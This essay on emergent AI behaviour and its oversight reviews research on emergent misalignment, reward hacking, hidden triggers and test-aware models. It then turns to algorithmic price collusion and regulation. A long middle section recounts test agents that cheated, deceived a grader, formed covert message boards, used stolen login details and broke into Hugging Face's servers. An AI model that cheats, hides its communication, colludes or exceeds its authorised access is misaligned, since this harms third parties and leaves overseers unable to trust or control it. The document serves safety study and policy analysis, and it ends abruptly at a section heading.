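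The AI company Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that a method called inoculation prompting can prevent emergent misalignment. The training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour, much as the users in Betley and colleagues' teaching example did. Anthropic also warns that effective prompts may be hard to choose in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

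Misalignment can come from reward hacking as well as from bad training examples. In reward hacking, a model learns to earn a high score by cheating, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests without doing its job. A 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues found that training a model to cheat on harmless tasks could make it more broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect with real programming tasks. Their model scored zero for misalignment on the main test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Reward hacking matters because developers routinely reward models for passing tests, whereas few would deliberately train one on insecure code.

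Checking training examples one at a time can also fail to catch data that makes a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, including 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

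### A skill and a disposition

Nobody planned either the ability to add or the tendency to recommend crimes, so an overseer cannot use the lack of a plan to tell which one is hazardous, but can use the earlier questions about exposure and response. Addition by itself can hardly hurt anyone, while a harmful disposition can reach everyone who talks to the model, including people in distress. The disposition appears across many subjects, so limiting the model to one topic may not contain it. Every copy of the model shares it, so one faulty round of training could affect millions of conversations at once. However, a developer who notices in time can withdraw or retrain the model.

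Many skills fall between these cases. The ability to find security flaws helps a company repair its software but also helps a criminal break into it, so the hazard depends on who can use the model and which systems it can access. A disposition to cause harm becomes more serious as the model gains such skills or the ability to act without asking for permission.

### Testing before release

A practical objection to Steinhardt's argument is that developers do not have to predict what a model will do if they can test it thoroughly before release. Emergent misalignment partly supports this, because the problem was obvious once Betley and colleagues asked general questions, and Wang and colleagues could correct it without forecasting anything.

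But testers will find misalignment only if they ask the right questions. A company that fine-tunes a model to write code will naturally test its code, but may not ask it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular word. Testers who did not know the trigger could easily approve such a model.

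Rare behaviour is hard to catch even without a trigger. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. In a million conversations a day, the model would give about 100 such answers.

A model may also behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. In the simulations in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. Testing before release also cannot cover changes customers later make by fine-tuning the model.

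Looking inside the model may reveal some problems that its answers do not. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or when three-quarters of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the ordinary test still showed no misalignment.

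The researchers found that feature by studying a problem they already knew about. When they repeated the first stage of the search without their misalignment questions, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that had become most active. Someone would still have had to examine those features and recognise which were dangerous.

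## Behaviour that arises among many AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Companies often run many agents at once. A developer who has tested one copy of a model thoroughly may still not know what a thousand copies will do when they can affect one another.

### A naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a simple game to study emergent behaviour among AI agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. Each group had 24 agents, all running the same language model. At each step a program drew two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games but did not mention a wider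 group. An agent therefore had a reason to match its current partner but none to seek general agreement.

The groups still settled on a single letter with all four models tested, three of them within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The agreement arises through positive feedback. The first matches are luck, but an agent nearly always repeats a letter that has just matched, which makes that letter more likely to match again. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 repeated its letter after 99.4 per cent of matches and switched after 97.3 per cent of mismatches.

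The groups also had preferences that the researchers did not find in single agents at the start of a game. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which over 10,000 trials is consistent with having no preference. By their third game, agents picked M 56 per cent of the time, and groups went on to favour M. This happened because of how the model responded to a run of failures. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time.

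The preference came from the individual model, but it appeared only once the model had a history. A tester could find it by giving one agent invented records of past games, but the number of possible records grows quickly with the number of letters. Five games can go in 4⁵ ways, or 1,024, with two letters and in 100⁵ ways, or 10 billion, with ten. In practice it is easier to run the group and watch, much as Bedau had to do with the R pentomino.

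In a further test, Ashery and colleagues let a group agree on one letter and then introduced agents that always picked the other. The share of these committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent (16 of 24, a majority), depending on the model and the letter. The agents in the 2 per cent case had shorter memories than those in the other groups. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. A few agents can therefore sometimes overturn a convention, but there is no general threshold.

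The experiment is good evidence that testing single agents can miss a bias. It is weak evidence about how often that will matter outside the laboratory, because a preference for the letter M is harmless and the agents in each group were copies of one model that met at random.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing software is a case where people do lose money. Competing firms would all earn more by charging high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a week at the competitive price and 15 if both charge more. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 20 for one week. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price for two weeks, the undercutter earns 20, 10 and 10, for a total of 40 instead of the 45 it would have earned by keeping its price high. High prices can therefore last without any agreement if each firm expects the other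 to retaliate.

Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple programs can learn this by trial and error. Their simulated firms used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge, given the prices in the last round. After each round it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × (profit + g × best score next round),

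where a sets how fast the program learns and g how much it values future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest score and now and then tries another at random.

Nobody told these pricing programs to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages. They typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually raised their prices again. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for high prices that algorithms reach without any human design to collude.

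The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which is too slow for most shops. Language models are much quicker. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models given the job of setting prices soon charged more than competition would allow, without instructions to collude. This was partly due to concern about starting a price war. Seemingly innocuous wording in the prompt also had a large effect. In the original experiments, agents set lower prices if the prompt mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. Agents can also avoid competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models running simulated firms decided how much of several goods to produce, and they divided the market between them.

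Some economists doubt that the simple programs really collude. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov argue in *Collusion by mistake* that Q-learning programs may charge high prices because they have not explored enough alternatives. When the programs were allowed to explore more thoroughly, they competed harder, and some more sophisticated programs took advantage of them. If the three economists are right, better software could lower prices. But Fish and colleagues found that language models, which are more sophisticated than Q-learning programs, still charged high prices.

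The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in pricing habits, such as much more frequent price changes. Stations without a nearby competitor earned no higher margins after adopting the software, and margins did not change where only one of two competing stations adopted it. Where both did, margins rose by about 28 per cent. The rise began about a year after adoption, which fits the idea that the programs had to learn.

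An inspector would see this pattern if the behaviour were emergent. Someone who tested the software at a station with no rival, or with a rival that set prices by hand, would have found nothing wrong. But the evidence is limited because the researchers inferred who had adopted the software and could not see inside it. They therefore could not rule out that in some places both stations bought from the same supplier, whose program treated its customers alike.

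### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report, and so did investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fuller account of what the agents did.

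The test, ExploitGym, measures skill at breaking into software. Each agent must attack a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible, because the flaw could not be used as the task required. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

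| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task leaves a request for help in a store of software that all the agents use; within hours more than 50 agents are exchanging messages there |
| 9 July | Agents work out how to calculate their flags and begin joint projects to deceive the grader |
| 10 July | An agent finds login details of Hugging Face users that are exposed on the internet |
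| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and most of those on the message board join in |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it with the attack |

About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through the message board. About 700 took part in the attack, or 688 according to *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), an article on the Hungarian science site Qubit. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI earlier, on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents in this test using an improvised message board, but saw no need to stop the test.

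The agents divided the work. One acted as a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some projects needed volunteers. For example, no agent can learn how the grading works on its own, because it stops running once it submits its answer. Several agents that had nearly used up their allotted time submitted answers in a way that sent information about the grading to the others, at some risk to their own results. Coordination sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

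### Motives and refusals

The agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone, because they had calculated their flags within hours and OpenAI's grader would have accepted them. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag not obtained in the intended way.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this imaginary check worked. They looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the grader or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or the records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. OpenAI's report describes the motive as finding solutions. Both accounts could be right for most of the agents, because at least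 86 of the 100 must have mentioned both motives.

These counts are rough. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also lacked time to check the classification of motives closely. The writer Venkatesh Rao cautions more generally that an agent's written reasoning is not a transparent record of the computation that produces its actions.

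Refusals were rare. One agent described the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen login details. When an agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher from a hijacked account, another vetoed the idea and the first complied. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in, and some of the rest may have been busy with something else. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

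### Whether the attack was emergent

Some writers treat the incident as a clear case of emergence. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* argues that no single model explains what the group did, and compares judging such a group by one model to judging a financial system by one bank. The newsletter essay *AI: the swarm is here* calls the result a form of collective cognition and says this does not require any of the agents to be conscious. It also points out that the agents rebuilt their channel after losing it. OpenAI wiped the earlier message board on 6 July, and agents had a new one two days later.

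Others think little of this behaviour needs a theory of groups to explain it. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one experimental model, and all of them were trying to pass the same test and could read the same board. Rao suggests that when agents share storage in this way, their messages resemble the internal state of a single system. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the agents were obediently pursuing a goal that people had given them.

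OpenAI's findings support this second view. During training, the experimental model earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems it was not supposed to touch. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this led them to improvise channels when the tool was missing. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more frequent as training went on. Agents had already used a similar message board during training, so the board of 8 July was less novel than it first appears.

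Agents that are copies of one another can still produce emergent behaviour, as those in the naming game did. Under the definition, a behaviour is emergent if the parts do not show it in isolation, which is true of some elements of the incident but not others.

| Behaviour | Did single agents show it? |
|---|---|
| Cheating on a task | Yes, repeatedly during training |
| Using somebody else's login details for Hugging Face | Yes: an agent in training did so in May to look for a missing file |
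| Asking unknown agents for help | Yes: the first agent to do so had no group to imitate |
| Learning about the grading from an agent that has finished | No: this takes at least two agents |
| Joining a large attack on another company | Unknown, because the investigators had no comparison group of isolated agents |

The last row matters most. Participation rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent after one of them found a way into Hugging Face's servers. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". This looks like contagion, in which each agent that joins makes the next more willing. But hundreds of copies of one model might also respond to the same news in the same way without influencing one another, just as investment funds that use the same model might all sell at once.

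Researchers could separate these explanations by giving impossible tasks to three sets of agents inside a sealed imitation of the internet. Each agent in the first set would work alone. Each agent in the second would also work alone, but would start with notes that contained everything the group had discovered and didn't mention other agents. Agents in the third would share a live message board.

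| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| All three sets attack at a similar rate | The flaws of single agents are enough |
| The second and third sets attack far more often than the first | Shared knowledge matters, and company does not |
| Only the third set attacks often | The agents' influence on one another matters |

Repeating the trial with a mixture of models would show how much of the behaviour depends on the agents being copies of the same model. The new trial would need a different main model, because OpenAI deactivated the experimental one after the incident and the investigators could not run it.

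A statistical test might also help. Riedl (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses information theory to distinguish a real team from a collection of individuals running side by side. The test checks whether the agents' joint state predicts what happens next better than their separate states do. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1, apparently at random, but their picks always add up to 1. Only someone watching both agents would see the pattern. Applying this test to 70,000 free-form messages would be much harder than applying it to a simple game.

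On present evidence, the model was willing to cheat even as a single agent, and the interaction among agents produced the scale of the attack and some of its methods. OpenAI reports that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when it ran them with the instructions and software that its customers use. If this early result is confirmed, correcting the behaviour of individual agents could prevent much of the harm, even if the coordination was emergent.

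### Lists of multi-agent risks

Two groups of researchers had tried to classify such failures before July 2026. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort them by what the agents want and whether cooperation would be welcome. We assigned the examples in the table to their categories.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with compatible goals get in one another's way | Copies of a language model each pick up one fork, and none can eat |
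| Conflict | Agents with different goals harm one another or bystanders | Trading agents race to sell first and push the price down |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people want them not to | Pricing programs keep petrol dear; agents under test share ways to cheat |

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists seven risk factors: information that some agents have and others lack, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, problems of trust and commitment, emergent agency, and security weaknesses that exist only because there are many agents. Emergent agency means that a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. The Hugging Face incident involves at least three of these factors, since discoveries spread through a network, the group could do things that its members could not, and the shared store of software was a security weakness only because many agents used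 it. The categories overlap too much to be used for counting incidents, but they work as a checklist.

In December 2025, Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, published its own classification of risks in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. The paper focuses on harm at the level of the whole system and bases its categories partly on two imagined scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. Scenarios are a reasonable way to find risks that have not occurred yet, but they cannot establish how likely those risks are. Hammond and colleagues also discuss many hypothetical cases, though they draw on more experiments and real events.

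Simulated societies fall somewhere between a scenario and an experiment. The company Emergence AI has built artificial worlds in which agents interact for a time, and has published accounts of what went wrong. How much such results show depends on how many times the company ran each world. If a world had an even chance of ending badly whichever model ran it, five such worlds, each run once with a different model, would all end the same way only one time in 16. The other 15 times, some models would appear safer than others purely by luck. Emergence AI also sells the remedy it recommends, so a repetition by researchers with nothing to sell would be more convincing than further runs by the company.

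## Whether emergence requires new forms of oversight

A company can test its own AI agents, but usually nobody is responsible for what happens when they meet the agents of other companies. The argument for new oversight runs as follows:

1. Some serious harms arise only in the whole.
2. Present oversight inspects the parts.
3. Inspecting the parts cannot reveal those harms.
4. So oversight must also address the whole.

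Supporters of oversight of the whole also have to show that it would prevent enough harm to justify its burdens. It might fail to prevent the harm, or its burdens might outweigh the harm. Many of the disagreements are about whether such oversight would be worthwhile.

### Harms that an inspector of parts would miss

Banks, power grids and petrol stations provide good evidence that some harm arises only from the system as a whole. The evidence for AI agents is thinner, and flaws in single agents may explain much of the worst incident so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were already willing to cheat on their own, and OpenAI reports that the setup its customers use makes such attacks over 100 times less likely. Perhaps developers who fix the flaws in each agent need not worry about how the group behaves.

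But growth in the number of agents could cancel out even a hundredfold cut in each agent's chance of starting an attack. If 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack on a given day, there is one attack a day on average. Cutting the chance to 1 in 100,000 reduces that to one every 100 days, but with 100,000 agents it is one a day again. Other agents may also join an attack once it has started.

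Inspecting parts one at a time can fail to reveal a harm but still prevent one. For example, an inspector can rule out deadlock between the booking programs by checking that each program takes the locks in the agreed order. Similarly, when each bank holds more equity, the whole network can absorb a larger loss.

However, somebody had to study the booking programs together to learn that the order of the locks mattered, and somebody would have to do so again if a new type of program arrived. The argument therefore supports giving someone the job of studying the whole system. It doesn't show that the job requires a new agency, or that inspectors should stop checking the individual parts.

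AI developers could do only some of this study themselves. If ten developers each have four models in use, there are 780 pairs of models, and only 60 of them consist of two models from the same developer. A developer can often buy access to a rival's released model and test it together with its own. But it can't test rivals' unreleased models this way, or reproduce all the instructions and tools that rivals' customers add.

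### What current AI law covers

Some oversight already covers whole systems, not just their parts. Central banks have monitored the financial system as a whole since the 2008 crisis, and aviation regulators certify complete aircraft. As of October 2026, AI law deals mostly with one model, one product or one company at a time.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for a danger from a general-purpose model, whereas financial regulators use the term for the failure of a whole system. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) object that the Act's definition largely ignores unpredictable and cascading risks. But they quote only the part of the definition that covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

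The full definition, in Article 3(65), has further conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either such harm or the models' reach. It must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

So the criticism is too harsh on these points, because the definition does include harm that spreads, and a model's wide use can be enough to meet it even if no one foresees a particular harm. But a value chain runs from suppliers to customers. A flaw in one model can spread down it to thousands of products, whereas the pricing programs of two rival petrol stations are not in each other's value chain. These programs also don't need advanced capabilities to keep prices high.

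*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it lets the European Commission designate others. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, questions whether measuring training computation is sufficient, or even necessary, for judging one model's risk. The measure is even less suitable for judging many models together, because a thousand small models could each stay below the threshold however they affected one another.

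The Act also covers deployed AI systems, with the strictest duties for listed uses such as hiring. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had sole responsibility for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms or search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities remain in charge in some exceptional cases. An incident involving several companies' agents could therefore fall to several authorities. A company that modifies another's system may become its legal provider, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains, but this rule does not settle who is responsible when two products interact.

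The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to covering interactions. Developers may sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers models, not AI systems, but signatories must also consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. The Code lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI models among possible sources of risk, and treats a risk as more serious if it moves fast, cascades or is hard to reverse.

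Each signatory does this only for its own model. If two companies' models colluded, each company might still report that its model had behaved well with the partners it chose for testing. The AI Office could compare the reports, but the Code does not require it to. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Failures between agents are not listed separately, so each developer has to decide whether they count as a further systemic risk.

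California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The model need not be the only cause, so the law could apply to a disaster involving several companies' systems. But the harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand incidents that each did $2 million of damage would not count. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law may also miss behaviour that nobody has thought of, because the risk must be foreseeable.

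Illinois adopted very similar definitions in SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Akerman points out that auditors will check whether a developer follows its own protocols. If those protocols don't cover other companies' agents, the auditor has no reason to examine those agents.

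In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The reported terms apply to each company separately, and no court can enforce them.

| | One model | Deployed system | Interactions between developers' systems |
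|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, with the strictest duties for listed uses | No specific duty |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Only as the setting in which the model works | Each developer considers them for its own model |
| California SB 53 | Yes | If the developer's use or deployment could lead to a catastrophe | Only if a developer's model materially contributes to a single catastrophe |
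| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with a yearly audit | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| White House accord | Through each company's own controls | Through each company's own controls | None reported |

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues expect AI regulators to be short of information. They therefore propose that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, that institutions adapt as they learn, and that the risk threshold for action suit systems in which failures cascade. A peer-reviewed version of their work, *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), appeared in the journal *Patterns*.

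To illustrate scale, they imagine a flaw in an automated share-trading tool that many firms use. A regulator would have to reach all of those firms before the flaw did serious damage, and people checking by hand might be too slow. They think automated checks may be necessary despite their risks, such as the checking software sharing the flaws of what it checks, which worried the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

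Kolt and colleagues base their proposal on adaptation on environmental policy, where officials revise rules as results come in. They prefer broad standards to detailed rules because nobody can write a rule for every contingency, but broad standards leave companies less certain of what the law requires. Making rules easy to revise also makes them easy to abolish. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Kolt and colleagues list as an adaptable framework.

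Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for intervention can weaken while regulators wait for better evidence. Closing a border may keep a disease out, but it does little once the disease is spreading inside the country. Similarly, a regulator might stop a company from publishing a model's parameters, but could not recall them after thousands of people had downloaded them.

This is a good argument about containment, but other kinds of intervention can work late. Governments and central banks eventually stopped the 2008 financial crisis, long after the chance to contain it had passed.

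Kolt and colleagues also argue that delay is often costlier than error, because damage multiplies in a cascade while the costs of early action often merely add up. A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a precaution costs C and there is a probability p that the threat is real. A regulator who acts at once pays C. One who waits until the facts are certain pays nothing if the threat turns out to be false. If it is real, the regulator still needs the precaution, and the threat has meanwhile done damage D. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p(C + D), and acting at once is cheaper if p is greater than

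C/(C + D).

The table assumes that the precaution costs $10 million and that the damage starts at $1 million.

| Months until the facts are certain | Probability that justifies acting at once, if damage doubles every month | The same, if damage grows by $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 6 | 14 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 10 | 1 per cent | 48 per cent |

If damage doubles every month and certainty takes ten months, a regulator should act even when it sees only a 1 per cent chance that the danger is real. That supports Kolt and colleagues, but 99 of every 100 such interventions would be unnecessary, and those 99 would cost $990 million in total. The false alarms might also make companies less willing to cooperate, much as residents of Joplin had stopped taking tornado sirens seriously.

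The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows how fast the damage will grow. In the early months, a problem that is about to level off can look just like one that will keep doubling. The harm from acting may also compound. Extra tests before a release have a fairly fixed cost, but a long ban on a technology could do more harm each year, as people miss out on the improvements that others would have built on it. Early action is easiest to defend when the measure is cheap and reversible, as in the example of extra safeguards for a model whose interim tests look worrying.

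Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. This approach is sensible if harm grows slowly enough for lawmakers to learn from companies' reports before the harm becomes serious.

### Whether rules based on risk must fail

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) goes further than Kolt and colleagues. Many AI rules sort systems by risk and put stricter duties on the riskier ones. Paz argues that this approach is structurally incapable of managing emergent harm, even with more accurate risk ratings, because risk comes from interactions and companies change their behaviour to suit the rules.

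He illustrates this with a regulator that requires bias audits for high-risk hiring software. A company responds by splitting its software into a filter, a recommendation program, and a human review stage. Each stage falls below the threshold for strict rules and none looks biased on its own, but together they still discriminate.

Every stage of a selection process can pass a test for discrimination while the process as a whole fails it. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80 per cent as a sign of discrimination. If women get through each of three stages at 85 per cent of the rate for men, each stage meets that standard, but the ratio over all three is 0.85³, or about 61 per cent.

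But an auditor could find this by comparing the applicants with the people hired. Under US guidelines adopted in 1978, employers were to check the result of the whole selection process first, and to examine the separate stages if that result was unequal. The EU's AI Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use of AI, so making the filter a separate program would not by itself avoid the rules. The regulator in the example has drawn the boundary of the system in the wrong place, and can correct that without giving up risk ratings.

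Paz writes that regulators repeatedly run into this pattern, but his example is imaginary and he gives no measurements. Displacement can also be partial. Under the British limits on bank lending, for example, foreign branches offset only about a third of the reduction. Paz makes a stronger case for simulating a rule before adopting it and measuring its results as well as compliance.

### Regulators and courts that already exist

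A sceptic can accept that harm arises from the system as a whole and still see no need for new oversight. An AI agent does harm in a particular setting, such as a market, a hospital or a power grid, and these settings usually have regulators who know them well. Those regulators can act on the harm whether or not AI caused it, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies another reason to take care.

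German petrol stations offer a test of this view. Since 2013 they have had to report their price changes to the national competition authority, so a sector regulator had data on the whole market without any law on AI. Economists used this data to detect the effect of pricing software, but the reporting requirement did not stop margins from rising. European and American competition law mainly forbids agreements between firms, and two programs that each learn to keep prices high may not have made any agreement.

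Sector regulators are poorly placed to deal with harm that crosses sectors. The attack on Hugging Face began during one technology company's test and reached another's servers, and neither company has a supervisor the way a bank does. But where harm stays within one sector, extending the existing regulator's powers will often be quicker than creating a new body.

### Paying for harm when nobody erred

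In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to show that someone was careless and that the harm would not have happened without that carelessness. A victim of emergent harm may be unable to show either. Suppose the trading agents of ten funds all sell at once, and sales by any eight of them would have been enough to cause a crash. Each fund can truthfully argue that the crash would have happened without it. If each agent also followed a sensible rule, no fund was careless, and the victims bear the loss.

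Lawmakers can instead make companies pay for harm without proof of carelessness, which lawyers call strict liability. A revised EU directive does this for defective products, including software, that reach the market from December 2026. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. But the directive covers only injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help drivers who had overpaid for petrol or victims of a trading crash.

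Dividing liability among companies can also weaken their incentive to prevent harm. Suppose ten companies' agents together cause damage of 100, any one company could prevent it by spending 15, and a court would divide the damage equally. A company that spent 15 would save itself only 10, so none does. If the companies shared the cost of prevention, each would pay only 1.5, but they would first have to learn that their agents were about to do harm together, which somebody who studied the system as a whole could tell them.

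If an accident at an American nuclear reactor costs more than its operator's insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute, regardless of who was to blame. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. AI companies could set up a similar scheme, although their contributions would be harder to calculate because insurers have much less experience of accidents involving AI agents.

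Companies may also call a failure emergent to avoid blame. After the mid-air collision over Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. The people who designed or staffed a system may have been careless even if everyone operating it at the time of an accident followed the rules. But fear of blame can keep people from reporting what they know. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

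### Complexity as a reason for any rule

Another objection is that complexity can justify any rule, so it doesn't help regulators choose between rules. Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should be ready to act early because complex systems are unpredictable. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued nearly the opposite in his 1974 Nobel lecture, saying that because officials can never know enough about a complex economy to control it, they should settle for creating conditions in which it can grow. *The AI Ecosystem Is Complex and Dynamic*, from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, also starts from the difficulty of predicting or controlling such systems. The AI Safety Book's *Conclusion* recommends "flexible strategies", which is too general to give a regulator much to act on.

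The objection is fair when an argument rests only on the word "complexity". It is weaker when the argument rests on quantities that a regulator can measure, such as how many firms depend on one model or how many further failures each failure triggers. Kolt and colleagues treat the number and strength of an AI system's connections to other systems as a central consideration. By that standard, a system with few connections needs less attention, so their approach does not justify every rule. They accept that researchers still have to work out how to apply such thresholds. It is reasonable to ask anyone who wants a rule because AI is complex what measurement would change their mind.

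### Data that nobody holds in one place

An overseer of the whole system would need information that is now scattered among AI developers, their customers and the owners of the systems that agents use. Developers who have signed the EU's Code of Practice must report any serious incident to the AI Office, including the chain of events and any related pattern of near misses. These reports can show how a failure spread, but they reveal much less about how agents normally interact, which an overseer would need to know to notice a change.

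Collecting such data has taken financial regulators a long time. They took nearly five months to publish their main report on the flash crash of May 2010. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered exchanges and brokers to build a single record of share orders, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020. A similar record for AI agents would contain trade secrets and private conversations, and would be an attractive target for hackers.

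An overseer might need far less information than a record of every trade. In its 2024 exercise, the Bank of England found a mismatch between funds' and banks' plans by comparing firms' answers.

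## Oversight measures that do not depend on prediction

Some measures for overseeing large systems work like a household fuse, which cuts off the current even if nobody foresaw which appliance would fail. Carhart and colleagues argue for such measures in infrastructure, where nobody can foresee every failure and engineers therefore also need to limit the consequences. These measures still require some knowledge.

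| Measure | Condition it addresses | What someone must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning signals | Feedback: the forces that return a system to normal are weakening | Which variable to watch |
| Automatic halts | Speed: harm grows faster than people can respond | What should trigger the halt, and how to stop safely |
| Separation, diversity and caps | Correlation: parts fail together or pass failures on | Which links and weaknesses the parts share |
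| Staged release, monitoring and incident reporting | Exposure: a new behaviour could reach many people at once | Who is exposed, and what counts as an incident |

### Slower recovery as a warning

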